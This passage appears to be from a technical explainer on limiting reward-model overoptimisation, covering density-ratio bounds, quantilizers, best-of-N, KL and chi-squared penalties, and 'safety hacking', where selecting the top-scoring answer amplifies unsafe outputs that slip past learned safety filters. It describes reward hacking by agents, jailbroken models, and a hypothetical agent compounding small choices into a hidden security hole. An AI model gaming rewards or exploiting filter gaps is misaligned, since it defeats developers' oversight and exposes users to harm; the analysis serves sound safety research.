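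The *reference distribution* is the starting model's probability distribution over answers. An answer's *density ratio* is its probability under the optimised policy divided by its probability under the reference distribution.

### The density-ratio bound

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference probability of an answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ for its probability after optimisation. Suppose that no answer becomes more than $C$ times as probable as before. Then for any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative,

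$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; C\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,c(y) = C\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

If $c$ is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for the rest, harmful answers become at most $C$ times as common. This holds for harms nobody has thought of, because the proof doesn't use any description of the harm.

The bound also applies to the size of the reward model's error. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 contained a phrase that raised its score from 0 to 1.1, so the average error was 0.0011. With $C=100$, the average error after optimisation is at most 0.11. Best-of-100 returned an answer with that phrase 9.5% of the time, for an average error of 0.105, so the bound is nearly tight.

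A similar argument limits how much true reward can be lost to errors in the reward model. Among all policies with density ratios up to $C$, let $\pi$ be the one with the highest proxy reward and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true reward. $\pi$ can have a lower true reward than $\pi^*$ only if the reward model underrates answers from $\pi^*$ or overrates answers from $\pi$. No answer is both underrated and overrated, and neither policy gives any answer more than $C$ times its probability under the starting model. The true reward of $\pi$ is therefore below that of $\pi^*$ by at most $C$ times the average error on the starting model's answers. This guarantee requires only that average error to be small, whereas the one in the previous section required a small error on every possible answer. However, graders need a larger sample to notice rarer flaws.

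### Quantilizers and best-of-N

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an optimiser with this kind of limit, called a *quantilizer*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it ranks the actions in a reference distribution by expected utility and picks a random one from the top few per cent. The reference distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so every action in that group becomes ten times as probable and all the others are ruled out. In general, a $q$-quantilizer has $C = 1/q$.

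For a given $C$, no policy achieves a higher average score than the quantilizer, which gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows. The limit is also no stricter than necessary. If designers know only the average cost under the reference distribution, all of that cost might come from a single action. A policy that made this action more than $C$ times as probable would then raise the expected cost by more than a factor of $C$. A commenter in the online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* regards this optimality result as the important part of Taylor's work, because the idea of staying close to a safe policy is already common in language-model training.

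The same commenter suggests best-of-N as a simpler method that is almost as good. To return an answer, best-of-N has to draw it at least once in $N$ attempts, which happens with probability at most $N\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Its density ratio is therefore at most $N$. Picking at random from the $k$ highest-scoring of $N$ draws lowers the limit to $N/k$. For the reward model with the flawed phrase, the two methods compare as follows:

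| Limit $C$ | Quantilizer: flawed answers | Quantilizer: true reward | Best-of-N: flawed answers | Best-of-N: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.94 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.95 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 63% | 0.37 |

At $C=1{,}000$, the top 0.1% consists entirely of flawed answers, so the quantilizer does worse than best-of-N. The limit guarantees only that flawed answers become at most 1,000 times as common, which gives no protection here.

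*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that moves between states, some of which show a false reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and one of them is corrupt, the agent settles in the corrupt state 1% of the time. A maximiser would always settle in the corrupt state if that state's false reward were the highest. The agent's average regret is close to zero when few states are corrupt. Other common ways of adding randomness, such as occasionally taking a random action, have no comparable guarantee.

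### The same distance measured in three ways

Developers limit an average over all answers more often than they limit the largest density ratio. *KL divergence* is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio under the optimised policy, and *chi-squared divergence* is the average of the ratio itself under the same policy, minus one.

Best-of-N makes it possible to compare the three measures. Rank the reference answers by score from 0 to 1. If there are no ties, an answer at rank $u$ has density ratio $Nu^{N-1}$, which gives

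$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 \big(Nu^{N-1}\big)^2\,du - 1 = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}-1, \qquad \text{KL} = \log N - 1 + \frac1N.$$

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites the KL formula as an upper bound that is exact under some assumptions. For $N=100$, the largest density ratio is 100, the chi-squared divergence is about 49 and the KL divergence is about 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

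Now take a harmful answer with reference probability $p$ of one in a million, and let an optimiser raise it to the highest probability $x$ that each limit allows. It uses up the least of its allowance if it scales down all the other answers equally. The three limits then become

$$x \le Cp, \qquad \frac{(x-p)^2}{p(1-p)} \le \chi^2, \qquad x\log\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-p} \le \text{KL}.$$

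- The density ratio allows $x = 100 \times 10^{-6}$, or one in 10,000.
- The chi-squared divergence allows about $\sqrt{49\times 10^{-6}} = 0.007$, or 0.7%.
- The KL divergence has no simple formula for $x$, but at $x=0.30$ the left-hand side is $3.78 - 0.25 = 3.53$, slightly below the limit of 3.6. The highest possible value is just over 30%.

Making the answer rarer helps a great deal under a density-ratio limit and very little under a KL limit:

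| Reference probability | Density ratio of 100 | Chi-squared of 49 | KL of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.7% | 31% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.02% | 20% |
| One in a trillion | 0.00000001% | 0.0007% | 15% |

Best-of-100 never makes the one-in-a-million answer more common than one in 10,000. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could have the same KL divergence and give that answer to nearly a third of its users. The 2022 overoptimisation curves plot true reward against KL divergence for only two particular optimisers, so they don't show how badly another optimiser could do at the same KL divergence.

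### Heavy-tailed errors

The differences between the three limits matter most when a few answers have enormous errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the severity of Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the goal and the measure. When the tail is long, optimising the measure can work against the goal.

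*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, under a KL penalty, some policies can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the starting model if the reward model's error is *heavy-tailed*. This means that very large errors are rare, but not exponentially rare.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model overrates one answer in $t^3$ by more than $t$ points, for any $t$ above 1. One answer in a trillion then has an error above 10,000 points. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model has a KL divergence of

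$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{10^{-12}} + 0.99\log 0.99 \approx 0.22 \text{ nats},$$

yet its average proxy reward rises by about 150 points. If it instead seeks out errors above a million points and gives those answers only 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence falls to 0.03 nats and the proxy reward rises by about 1,500. The optimiser can continue like this indefinitely, gaining more proxy reward while moving less. The true reward hardly changes, because almost all the answers are the same as before.

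This doesn't work with a *light-tailed* error. If the share of answers with an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, the optimiser would need a KL divergence of about 100 nats to make 1% of its answers have errors above 10,000 points.

Density-ratio and chi-squared limits still work in the heavy-tailed example, where the average error under the starting model is 1.5 points:

| Limit | What the bound needs from the error | Highest average error it allows in the example |
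|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of 100 | A finite average | 7.0 points |
| Chi-squared of 49 | A finite variance | 7.0 points |
| KL of 3.6 | Tails that shrink exponentially | No limit |

Kwa and colleagues also show that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach an arbitrarily high true reward. This result can apply only where the true reward has no maximum. In the example with the flawed phrase, the true reward can't exceed 1 and no error is larger than 1.1 points, but strong optimisation still brings the true reward down to zero.

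To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues adapted an optimisation method that searches for extreme scores. The reward models they measured had tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that heavy-tailed distributions are common elsewhere, so future sources of reward could differ. A score based on money earned or website visits might well have a heavy tail.

### Chi-squared penalties

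The chi-squared divergence appears in guarantees because it limits how far an average can move. If a quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference distribution, optimisation can change its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

*Correlated Proxies* uses a bound of this kind. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation $r$ under the reference distribution, and measure each in its own standard deviations from its reference average. The proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Optimisation can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from true reward:

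$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

With the flawed phrase, the correlation is 0.99. For best-of-100, the formula guarantees a gain in true reward of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.4. From about 500 draws, the formula no longer guarantees any gain, and from about 700, the true reward is lower than at the start.

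Developers can subtract a multiple of the chi-squared divergence from the training objective, just as they commonly do with the KL divergence. The two penalties lead to very different policies. With a KL penalty, the optimal density ratio grows exponentially with the score $\hat r$. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\chi^2$, where $\lambda$ sets its weight, the ratio grows only linearly:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y)-\mu}{\lambda}\Big\},$$

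The constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, an answer can become at most 11 times as probable, whereas a KL penalty of the same weight would allow it to become up to about 22,000 times as probable.

Huang and colleagues have developed this approach for both training and sampling. According to Aminian and colleagues, Huang and colleagues' 2025 work shows that best-of-N overoptimises when $N$ is large relative to the accuracy of the reward model, and proposes a method based on chi-squared regularisation. Aminian and colleagues study a softer best-of-N, which returns one of $N$ draws with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat r}$. They find that this helps most when the reward model is poor. Its density ratio is also at most $N$, because it still returns one of $N$ draws.

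### Guarantees from 2026 and their assumptions

Chi-squared training methods need to know the distribution that produced the answers in the comparisons, and developers often don't, for example when another company's model wrote them. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, present a method called PEPO that works without this knowledge. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model:

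1. Split the comparisons into several equal parts.
2. Train a separate copy of the language model on each part, with a correction that makes it more cautious about answers that appear rarely.
3. Give each answer a probability roughly proportional to the lowest that any copy assigns to it.

The guarantee compares PEPO with any other policy $\pi^*$. With $n$ comparisons, PEPO's expected reward, minus the usual KL penalty, falls short of that policy's by at most an amount proportional to

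$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}}, \qquad C^* = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the answers and the expectation is over prompts. $C^*$ is the chi-squared divergence plus one. If the data come from the starting model and the other policy is best-of-100, then $C^*$ is about 50, so the same bound takes about 50 times as many comparisons as it would for the starting model itself. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the least well-covered policy, including policies that nobody would want.

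The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that people choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that there are finitely many prompts and answers. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of possible answers. Even if every answer were only two words long, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, that square would be about $6\times10^{18}$, so the theorem gives no usable figure for a language model. The Bradley–Terry assumption also excludes systematic mistakes by the graders, which every copy of the model would share.

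PEPO did better in experiments than the size of the bound suggests. A judge compared each method's answers with the initial model's. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's rose and then levelled off, provided there were two or three copies. At its best, PEPO won 76% of comparisons on a Llama model, compared with 71% for a chi-squared method. Barla and colleagues point out that the answers in this test came from other models, which violated the chi-squared method's assumption, and that the gap narrows when the assumption holds.

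*Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related limit to model-based control. The optimiser learns from recorded data and from rollouts of a learned dynamics model. A second model estimates how common each predicted state and action is in the recordings, and the optimiser loses reward for rare ones. In a test on medical records, in which cases of insufficient treatment are rare, the method improved clinical measures compared with earlier methods. Better detection of unfamiliar states generally led to better policies when the dynamics were stable, but not when they were uncertain.

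The guarantee needs four assumptions:

- Rewards are bounded.
- The dynamics model's error is small wherever the data are dense, apart from a fixed remainder.
- The estimated log-density is off by at most a fixed amount everywhere.
- The reward model's error is below a fixed bound for every state and action.

The fourth assumption is the uniform bound that no finite set of comparisons can confirm for a language model's reward model. It's more plausible for a medical score computed from a few measured quantities. The penalty for rare states has a maximum, so without this assumption the optimiser could still favour a sufficiently overrated state.

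### Caps on the score

A designer can also limit the proxy reward itself. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed raising each component of the reward during training only to the point where it stops being a useful guide.

Suppose that scores above 0.9 count as 0.9 in the example with the flawed phrase. About 10% of the starting model's answers then tie for the top score, and about 1% of those are flawed. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it behaves like a 0.1-quantilizer, returning a flawed answer about 1% of the time and achieving an average true reward of 0.94, even after a million draws.

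The random tie-breaking is essential, because a reinforcement-learning policy that always writes the flawed phrase also gets the maximum score of 0.9. The cap removes any extra reward for always writing the phrase, but doesn't prevent the policy from doing so. Adding a KL penalty helps, because the optimiser then selects the policy closest to the starting model among those with equal scores. To choose the cap, developers also have to know roughly where the score stops being reliable, which requires some measurements of true reward.

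Other designs do not maximise at all. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that aims for a range of acceptable results, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. Many plans usually qualify, so the agent can choose a cautious one. The algorithm plans with a complete model of a finite environment, so errors in the model can lead to results outside the range. The guarantee also covers only expected totals, so an agent that bought either no fruit or twenty pieces, with equal probability, would meet a target of ten.

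### Inside or outside the optimiser

A KL or chi-squared penalty in the training objective is a soft constraint inside the optimiser. A high enough score outweighs it, as the tripled product price outweighed the pressure penalty in the reactor. Training also applies the penalty only to an average over many prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to answers that are 1,000 nats from the reference distribution, that prompt adds just 0.1 nats to the average.

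A sample budget can be enforced from outside the optimiser. A fixed program draws $N$ answers from an unchanged copy of the starting model, sends them to the reward model and returns one of them. However wrong the reward model is, no answer becomes more than $N$ times as probable as it was under the starting model. Like the clamp on the reactor's feed, this program is simple enough to test thoroughly, but the limit still depends on nobody being able to rerun the program. If an automated system runs best-of-100 fifty times and keeps the highest-scoring result, the limit rises to 5,000.

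Developers can enforce a density ratio on a trained policy too, because they can calculate how probable each of the two language models makes a given text. The check would work as follows:

1. The optimised model proposes an answer, and a separate program calculates its density ratio $\rho$.
2. If $\rho$ is at most $C$, the answer passes.
3. If $\rho$ is larger, the answer passes with probability $C/\rho$.
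4. If it does not pass, the program returns a fresh answer from the starting model.

Passed answers contribute at most $C\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to the probability of any answer $y$, and replacements add at most $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The final density ratio is therefore at most $C+1$, however the optimised model was trained. The program works like a safety filter, with the starting model as the backup. But it would often replace the answers of a heavily optimised model. At a distance of 10 nats, a typical answer has a density ratio of about 22,000, so with $C=100$ only about one typical answer in 220 would pass.

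### Harm already in the reference distribution

Every bound in this section is relative to the reference distribution. If the starting model gives one harmful answer in 1,000, a limit of $C=100$ allows up to one in ten. Developers can improve the starting model first, but a strict target is hard to verify. To keep harmful answers below one in a million with $C=100$, the starting model's rate must be below one in 100 million. To establish this with 95% confidence, graders would have to check about 300 million random answers and find no harm in any of them.

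A density-ratio limit completely rules out only those answers that have zero probability under the reference. This could enforce a hard limit for a controller that picks from a fixed list of approved actions. But a language model usually gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the limit would not fully exclude harmful ones.

An action can also be harmful because it starts another optimiser that has no limit. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unusual under the reference distribution. This protection is limited, because a quantilizer can still make delegation more likely, up to the bound on the density ratio. If people in the reference data often launch unrestricted software agents, a quantilizer will probably do so as well.

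There is a less obvious problem when ordinary behaviour does a lot of unmeasured good as well as unmeasured harm. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides the true reward into an explicit part $U$, which the quantilizer optimises, and an implicit part, which nobody has written down. Suppose the implicit part averages at least $-k$ in human demonstrations and never exceeds $c$. A $q$-quantilizer based on these demonstrations then satisfies

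$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

With $q = 0.1$, $k = 0.01$ and $c = 0$, the loss from the implicit part is at most 0.1, but it can reach 4.6 if $c$ is 0.5. In the demonstrations, good effects may have offset serious harm, and the quantilizer might select the harmful actions without the good ones. Carey shows that quantilization loses its advantage when the implicit part has no upper limit. Copying people directly, or in some cases full optimisation, then has the better guarantee.

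Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement-learning agent leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball game, the agent was meant to score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers achieved more true reward than the reinforcement-learning agents in all three environments. They did clearly better than imitation of people only with the hopping robot, at $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theorem covers only the pinball game, and it applies only to an exact quantilizer, whereas the networks learned an approximate one from a limited number of demonstrations.

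### Ratios that multiply over steps

A 0.1-quantilizer that acts once can make an action at most 10 times as probable as it is under the trusted behaviour. If it acts ten times in a row, the limits multiply, so a particular sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as probable.

Suppose an agent edits a program in ten steps, and creating a hidden security hole requires one particular choice at each step. The starting model makes each required choice one time in 20, so it would complete the hole about once in 10 trillion tasks. If the required choice is in the top 10% at every step, the quantilizer makes it half the time and completes the hole about once in 1,000 tasks, even though no single edit has become more than ten times as likely.

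Separate tasks are less of a problem, because if ten decisions don't affect one another and their harms add up, the total expected harm grows at most tenfold. The large factor matters when harm depends on a combination of actions.

The remedy is to apply the limit to the whole sequence. For a language model, this means comparing complete answers rather than individual words, because a density ratio of just 1.05 per word can compound to about 40 billion over 500 words. An agent would have to generate many complete ten-step attempts and pick one from the top 10%. It can do this for a program in an isolated test environment, but not for a chemical plant, where it can't run several attempts and keep only one. If it runs them in a simulation instead, the limit still holds for the plans it selects, but model error can make their real effects differ from the simulated ones.

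### The cost of limited optimisation

A density-ratio limit restricts good answers as much as bad ones. If the starting model solves a problem once in a million attempts, best-of-100 solves it at most once in 10,000. Developers need about 693,000 draws for an even chance of finding the solution, and with that many draws an equally rare harmful answer can become about as common.

Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that limited optimisation gave up too much performance. This seems right for work that depends on discovering something new, but a starting model that is already good at a task loses much less. With the flawed phrase, a quantilizer limited to a factor of 31 gets 95% of the highest possible true reward, and loosening the limit makes the result worse.

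Developers can recover some novelty by treating the optimised system as the new starting model and optimising again. Three rounds with $C=100$ allow a factor of a million relative to the original model. This is reasonable only if people check the new model's behaviour after each round, because the original error estimate no longer gives much protection.

Taylor suggests an approach that MIRI calls targeted-impact quantilization, which requires low impact only within a restricted domain and allows larger effects elsewhere. For example, a system that designs proteins could search freely for new molecules on a computer but stay close to established practice when it orders materials or operates laboratory equipment. Its developers would still have to identify every way a protein it designs could cause harm outside the computer.

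## Learned filters on what a reward optimiser may return

A filter rejects candidate answers that break a rule, and the optimiser picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. Unlike a density-ratio limit, a filter can block harmful answers while leaving good ones available. The protection this gives depends on whether the filter tests the rule exactly or has only learned to recognise violations.

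### Exact checks

Suppose developers want a fast sorting function. A language model writes many candidate programs, unit tests reject every program that gives a wrong result on any of 20 test lists, and the optimiser returns the fastest program left. The returned program passes all 20 tests, however many candidates the model writes. But a program that just looks up 20 stored answers also passes, and if the model writes one that runs faster than the programs that really sort, the optimiser returns it.

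A *proof checker* is stricter because it verifies a formal proof that the program has a stated property for every possible input. But the stated property may be too weak. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies "the output is in order", and it runs very fast. The sorting example from the Simplex architecture avoided both problems by testing every output and comparing its items with the original ones.

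A fixed rule can be just as exact. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one phrase, a rule that rejects every answer containing the phrase would let best-of-N approach the highest possible true reward, with no later decline. But someone has to know about the phrase first, and the rule would not catch a second overrated phrase.

An exact check never accepts an answer that violates the property it tests, however many answers are drawn. It doesn't correct errors in the reward, so the optimiser still favours any permitted answer that the reward overrates.

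Developers also use exact checks as rewards. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study training in which a model earns reward when its program passes unit tests or its answer to a maths problem is correct. They prove lower bounds on how well a trained model will do on new tasks from the same distribution. In four domains, the bounds lie within 6–11% of the trained models' measured accuracy. This result is much firmer than any for a learned reward model, but for programming it covers only how often programs pass their tests, so an incorrect program that passes counts as a success.

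### Safety hacking

Nobody can write an exact test for "this answer would help someone commit a crime", so developers train a classifier to recognise such answers. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when an optimiser selects from the answers that such a classifier accepts. Their system, *constrained best-of-N*, works as follows:

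1. An unchanged language model draws $N$ answers to a prompt.
2. A learned filter gives each answer a safety score and rejects those below a threshold.
3. The system returns the accepted answer with the highest proxy reward, or no answer if the filter has rejected them all.

*Safety hacking* occurs when the filter accepts an unsafe answer and the optimiser returns it. It requires no intent from the language model, which only supplies random draws.

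Two errors can lead the optimiser to return an unsafe answer. *Contamination* is the presence of unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepted. *Amplification* occurs when choosing the accepted answer with the highest proxy reward further increases the chance of returning an unsafe one.

The share of accepted answers that are unsafe depends on the prompt as well as the filter. Suppose a filter accepts every safe answer and catches 99% of unsafe ones. If 2% of the model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, about one accepted answer in 5,000 is unsafe. If 98% of the model's answers are unsafe, as might happen when a user has found a way round its safety training, about a third of the accepted answers are unsafe.

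### How selection amplifies the filter's mistakes

To measure amplification, Wachi and colleagues compare the highest scores that safe and unsafe answers reach. For a single draw, let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that the answer is safe, passes the filter and has a proxy reward above $t$. Let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe answer. If no safe accepted answer scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe accepted answer does, the system must return an unsafe answer. The probability of this is

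$$(1-\Psi_A)^N - (1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N,$$

which is therefore a lower bound on the probability of safety hacking. In the opposite case, where at least one safe accepted answer scores above $t$ and no unsafe one does, safety hacking is impossible. This gives the upper bound

$$1-(1-\Psi_B)^N + (1-\Psi_A-\Psi_B)^N.$$

Both bounds hold for every threshold $t$, so an analyst can choose the most informative threshold for each.

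For example, suppose one draw in 100 is an unsafe accepted answer that scores above 5, and one in 1,000 is a safe accepted answer that scores above 5. With $N=100$, the system returns an unsafe answer between 57% and 97% of the time.

Wachi and colleagues also work out a case in which no safe accepted answer scores above $t$, so $\Psi_A=0$, and $\Psi_B=0.01$. The lower bound is then $1-0.99^N$, which is 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500. The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but with more draws the optimiser is much more likely to return one of the filter's rare mistakes.

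Safe answers don't need a strict maximum score for this to happen. The probability of safety hacking approaches one as $N$ grows if there are thresholds $t_N$ for which

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N)\to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N)\to\infty.$$

These products are the expected numbers of safe and unsafe accepted answers above the threshold. As the system draws more answers, the threshold can rise so that almost no safe answers exceed it but more and more unsafe ones do.

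The condition holds, for example, when true rewards have a limited range and the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a larger standard deviation on unsafe accepted answers than on safe ones. The highest error in $N$ draws grows roughly in proportion to the standard deviation times $\sqrt{\log N}$, so an unsafe answer eventually has the highest score, however rare such answers are. Without the limit on true rewards, a safe answer could win through its true quality. If the condition holds for only 5% of prompts, the overall rate of safety hacking still approaches at least 5% as $N$ grows.

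### Small average errors

A more accurate filter makes safety hacking rarer at any given $N$, but doesn't prevent it at a large enough $N$. Wachi and colleagues prove this with an example in which a model can give only two answers, one safe and one unsafe. The unsafe answer has probability $\varepsilon$, just passes the filter's threshold $b$, and gets a slightly higher proxy reward than the safe one. The filter's root-mean-square error is $b\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the reward model's error is also proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. The system returns the unsafe answer with probability

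$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the threshold is 0.95, the filter's error is less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. But with about 3 million draws, the optimiser returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

The result depends on increasing $N$ after choosing the filter. If developers fix $N$ first, a better filter does give a guarantee. Best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as common, so the probability of returning the unsafe one is at most $N\varepsilon$. A filter's error rate is therefore of little use unless developers also state how many answers the optimiser may choose from.

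### A simulation with one unsafe answer in a hundred

Wachi and colleagues simulated the effect with three kinds of answer and a filter threshold of 0.8:

| Kind of answer | Share of draws | Filter's score | True reward | Standard deviation of reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and accepted | 39% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe but accepted | 1% | 0.90 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected | 60% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

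With one draw, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe, close to the 2.5% expected from the shares in the table. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. About 3,200 of those draws are safe and accepted, and the best of them scores about 1.5. Only about 80 are unsafe and accepted, but the best of those scores about 2.6.

The researchers also ran control experiments to find the cause. When the system picked an accepted answer at random, the unsafe share stayed near its starting level for every $N$. When the reward errors on unsafe answers had the same standard deviation as on safe ones, safety hacking disappeared by 32 draws. When the standard deviation on unsafe answers was 0.6, safety hacking reached 70% with 8,192 draws. Drawing many answers is therefore harmful only if some unsafe answers pass the filter and get exceptionally high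 scores. If the reward model ranks the accepted answers well, more draws can make the result safer.

### The same filter with two reward models

The simulation had the heavier tail built in, so Wachi and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. They took 714 test prompts, mostly requests for harmful help, from three public collections and drew 256 answers to each from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, filtered the answers with a strict threshold of 0.95. Two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, then each ranked the accepted answers. A separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite determined which answers counted as unsafe.

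With one draw, 9.1% of returned answers were unsafe. With 256 draws, the rate rose to 13.4% under Beaver and fell to 6.8% under Skywork.

To explain the difference, Wachi and colleagues separate two ways the system can return an unsafe answer. Either the filter accepted no safe answer to that prompt, or it accepted both safe and unsafe answers and an unsafe one scored highest.

| Why the returned answer was unsafe | One draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
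|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer was available | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (differences are due to rounding) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

More draws make it more likely that at least one safe answer is available, so the first cause becomes much less common. The drop is the same under both reward models because the answers, the filter's decisions and the safety labels are identical. The second cause requires at least two draws and accounts for the whole difference between the reward models. Beaver gave its highest scores disproportionately to unsafe answers, and Skywork to safe ones.

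Beaver's training may explain part of this. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained the reward model on helpfulness alone. By that standard, a complete, well-organised answer to a question about becoming a serial killer is better than a refusal. Little in this training leads the reward model to score safe answers higher, so the filter has to catch every unsafe one.

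Wachi and colleagues repeated the Beaver experiment with another filter, ShieldGemma. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a small increase given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points. The causes changed much more clearly. Cases with no safe answer available fell from 12.1% to 1.0%, while cases in which an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones rose from zero to 13.8%.

Most of the prompts were attempts to obtain harmful answers, so these percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users would receive them. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, so the true rates are uncertain. The 13.4% rate is far below the near-certainty in the simulation. The experiment shows amplification over 256 draws, but not what would happen with a million. Skywork's good results up to 256 draws also do not guarantee good results beyond that.

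Grading a random sample of accepted answers would reveal only contamination. To detect amplification as well, graders have to check the answers the complete system returns at the $N$ it will use.

### A chi-squared limit around the accepted answers

Wachi and colleagues propose to limit amplification with the chi-squared divergence, this time measured from the distribution of *accepted* answers. Let $\kappa$ be the unsafe share of that distribution. The bound from the previous section on how far an average can move then gives

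$$P(\text{unsafe}) \;\le\; \kappa + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

The number of draws does not appear in this bound. If $\chi^2$ is zero, the system returns a random accepted answer, and the unsafe share is exactly $\kappa$.

*Constrained pessimistic sampling* clips the proxy rewards to a fixed range of width $R$. It then weights the accepted answers by the linear rule that a chi-squared penalty produces, and samples one according to those weights. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour high rewards, and the chi-squared divergence is at most $R/\beta$.

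In the simulation, $\kappa$ is 0.025 and the clipped range is 4 wide, so with $\beta=1$ the bound is 34%. The density-ratio bound is tighter. No weight can exceed $1+R/\beta=5$, so the unsafe share is at most 12.5%. The method returned unsafe answers about 2% of the time at every number of draws. With $\beta=0.02$, the weights may favour high rewards so strongly that neither bound is useful, and the unsafe share reached 15% with 8,192 draws.

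The method does not reduce contamination, because it has no information about which accepted answers are unsafe. If a third of the accepted answers to a prompt are unsafe, the method may return an unsafe answer a third of the time or more.

The limit can also do harm when the reward model happens to favour safe answers. With Skywork and 256 draws, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for simply picking the highest-scoring answer. Skywork's top choices were safer than a random accepted answer, so limiting the selection lost some of that advantage. The limit protects against a bad reward model but gives somewhat worse results with a good one. This tradeoff seems worthwhile when developers can't measure which kind they have.

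### A limit on average cost

Developers can also train a *cost model*, which scores how harmful each answer is instead of accepting or rejecting it, and tell the optimiser to keep the cost low. Dai and colleagues introduced this approach for language models. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and also chose the more harmful of two answers. The researchers then trained the cost model to give harmful answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs.

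Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues wrote down this requirement but judged it difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) likewise describes the problem as hard to solve with neural networks, because the limit applies to every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limited the *average* cost and trained the language model to maximise

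$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + d\big),$$

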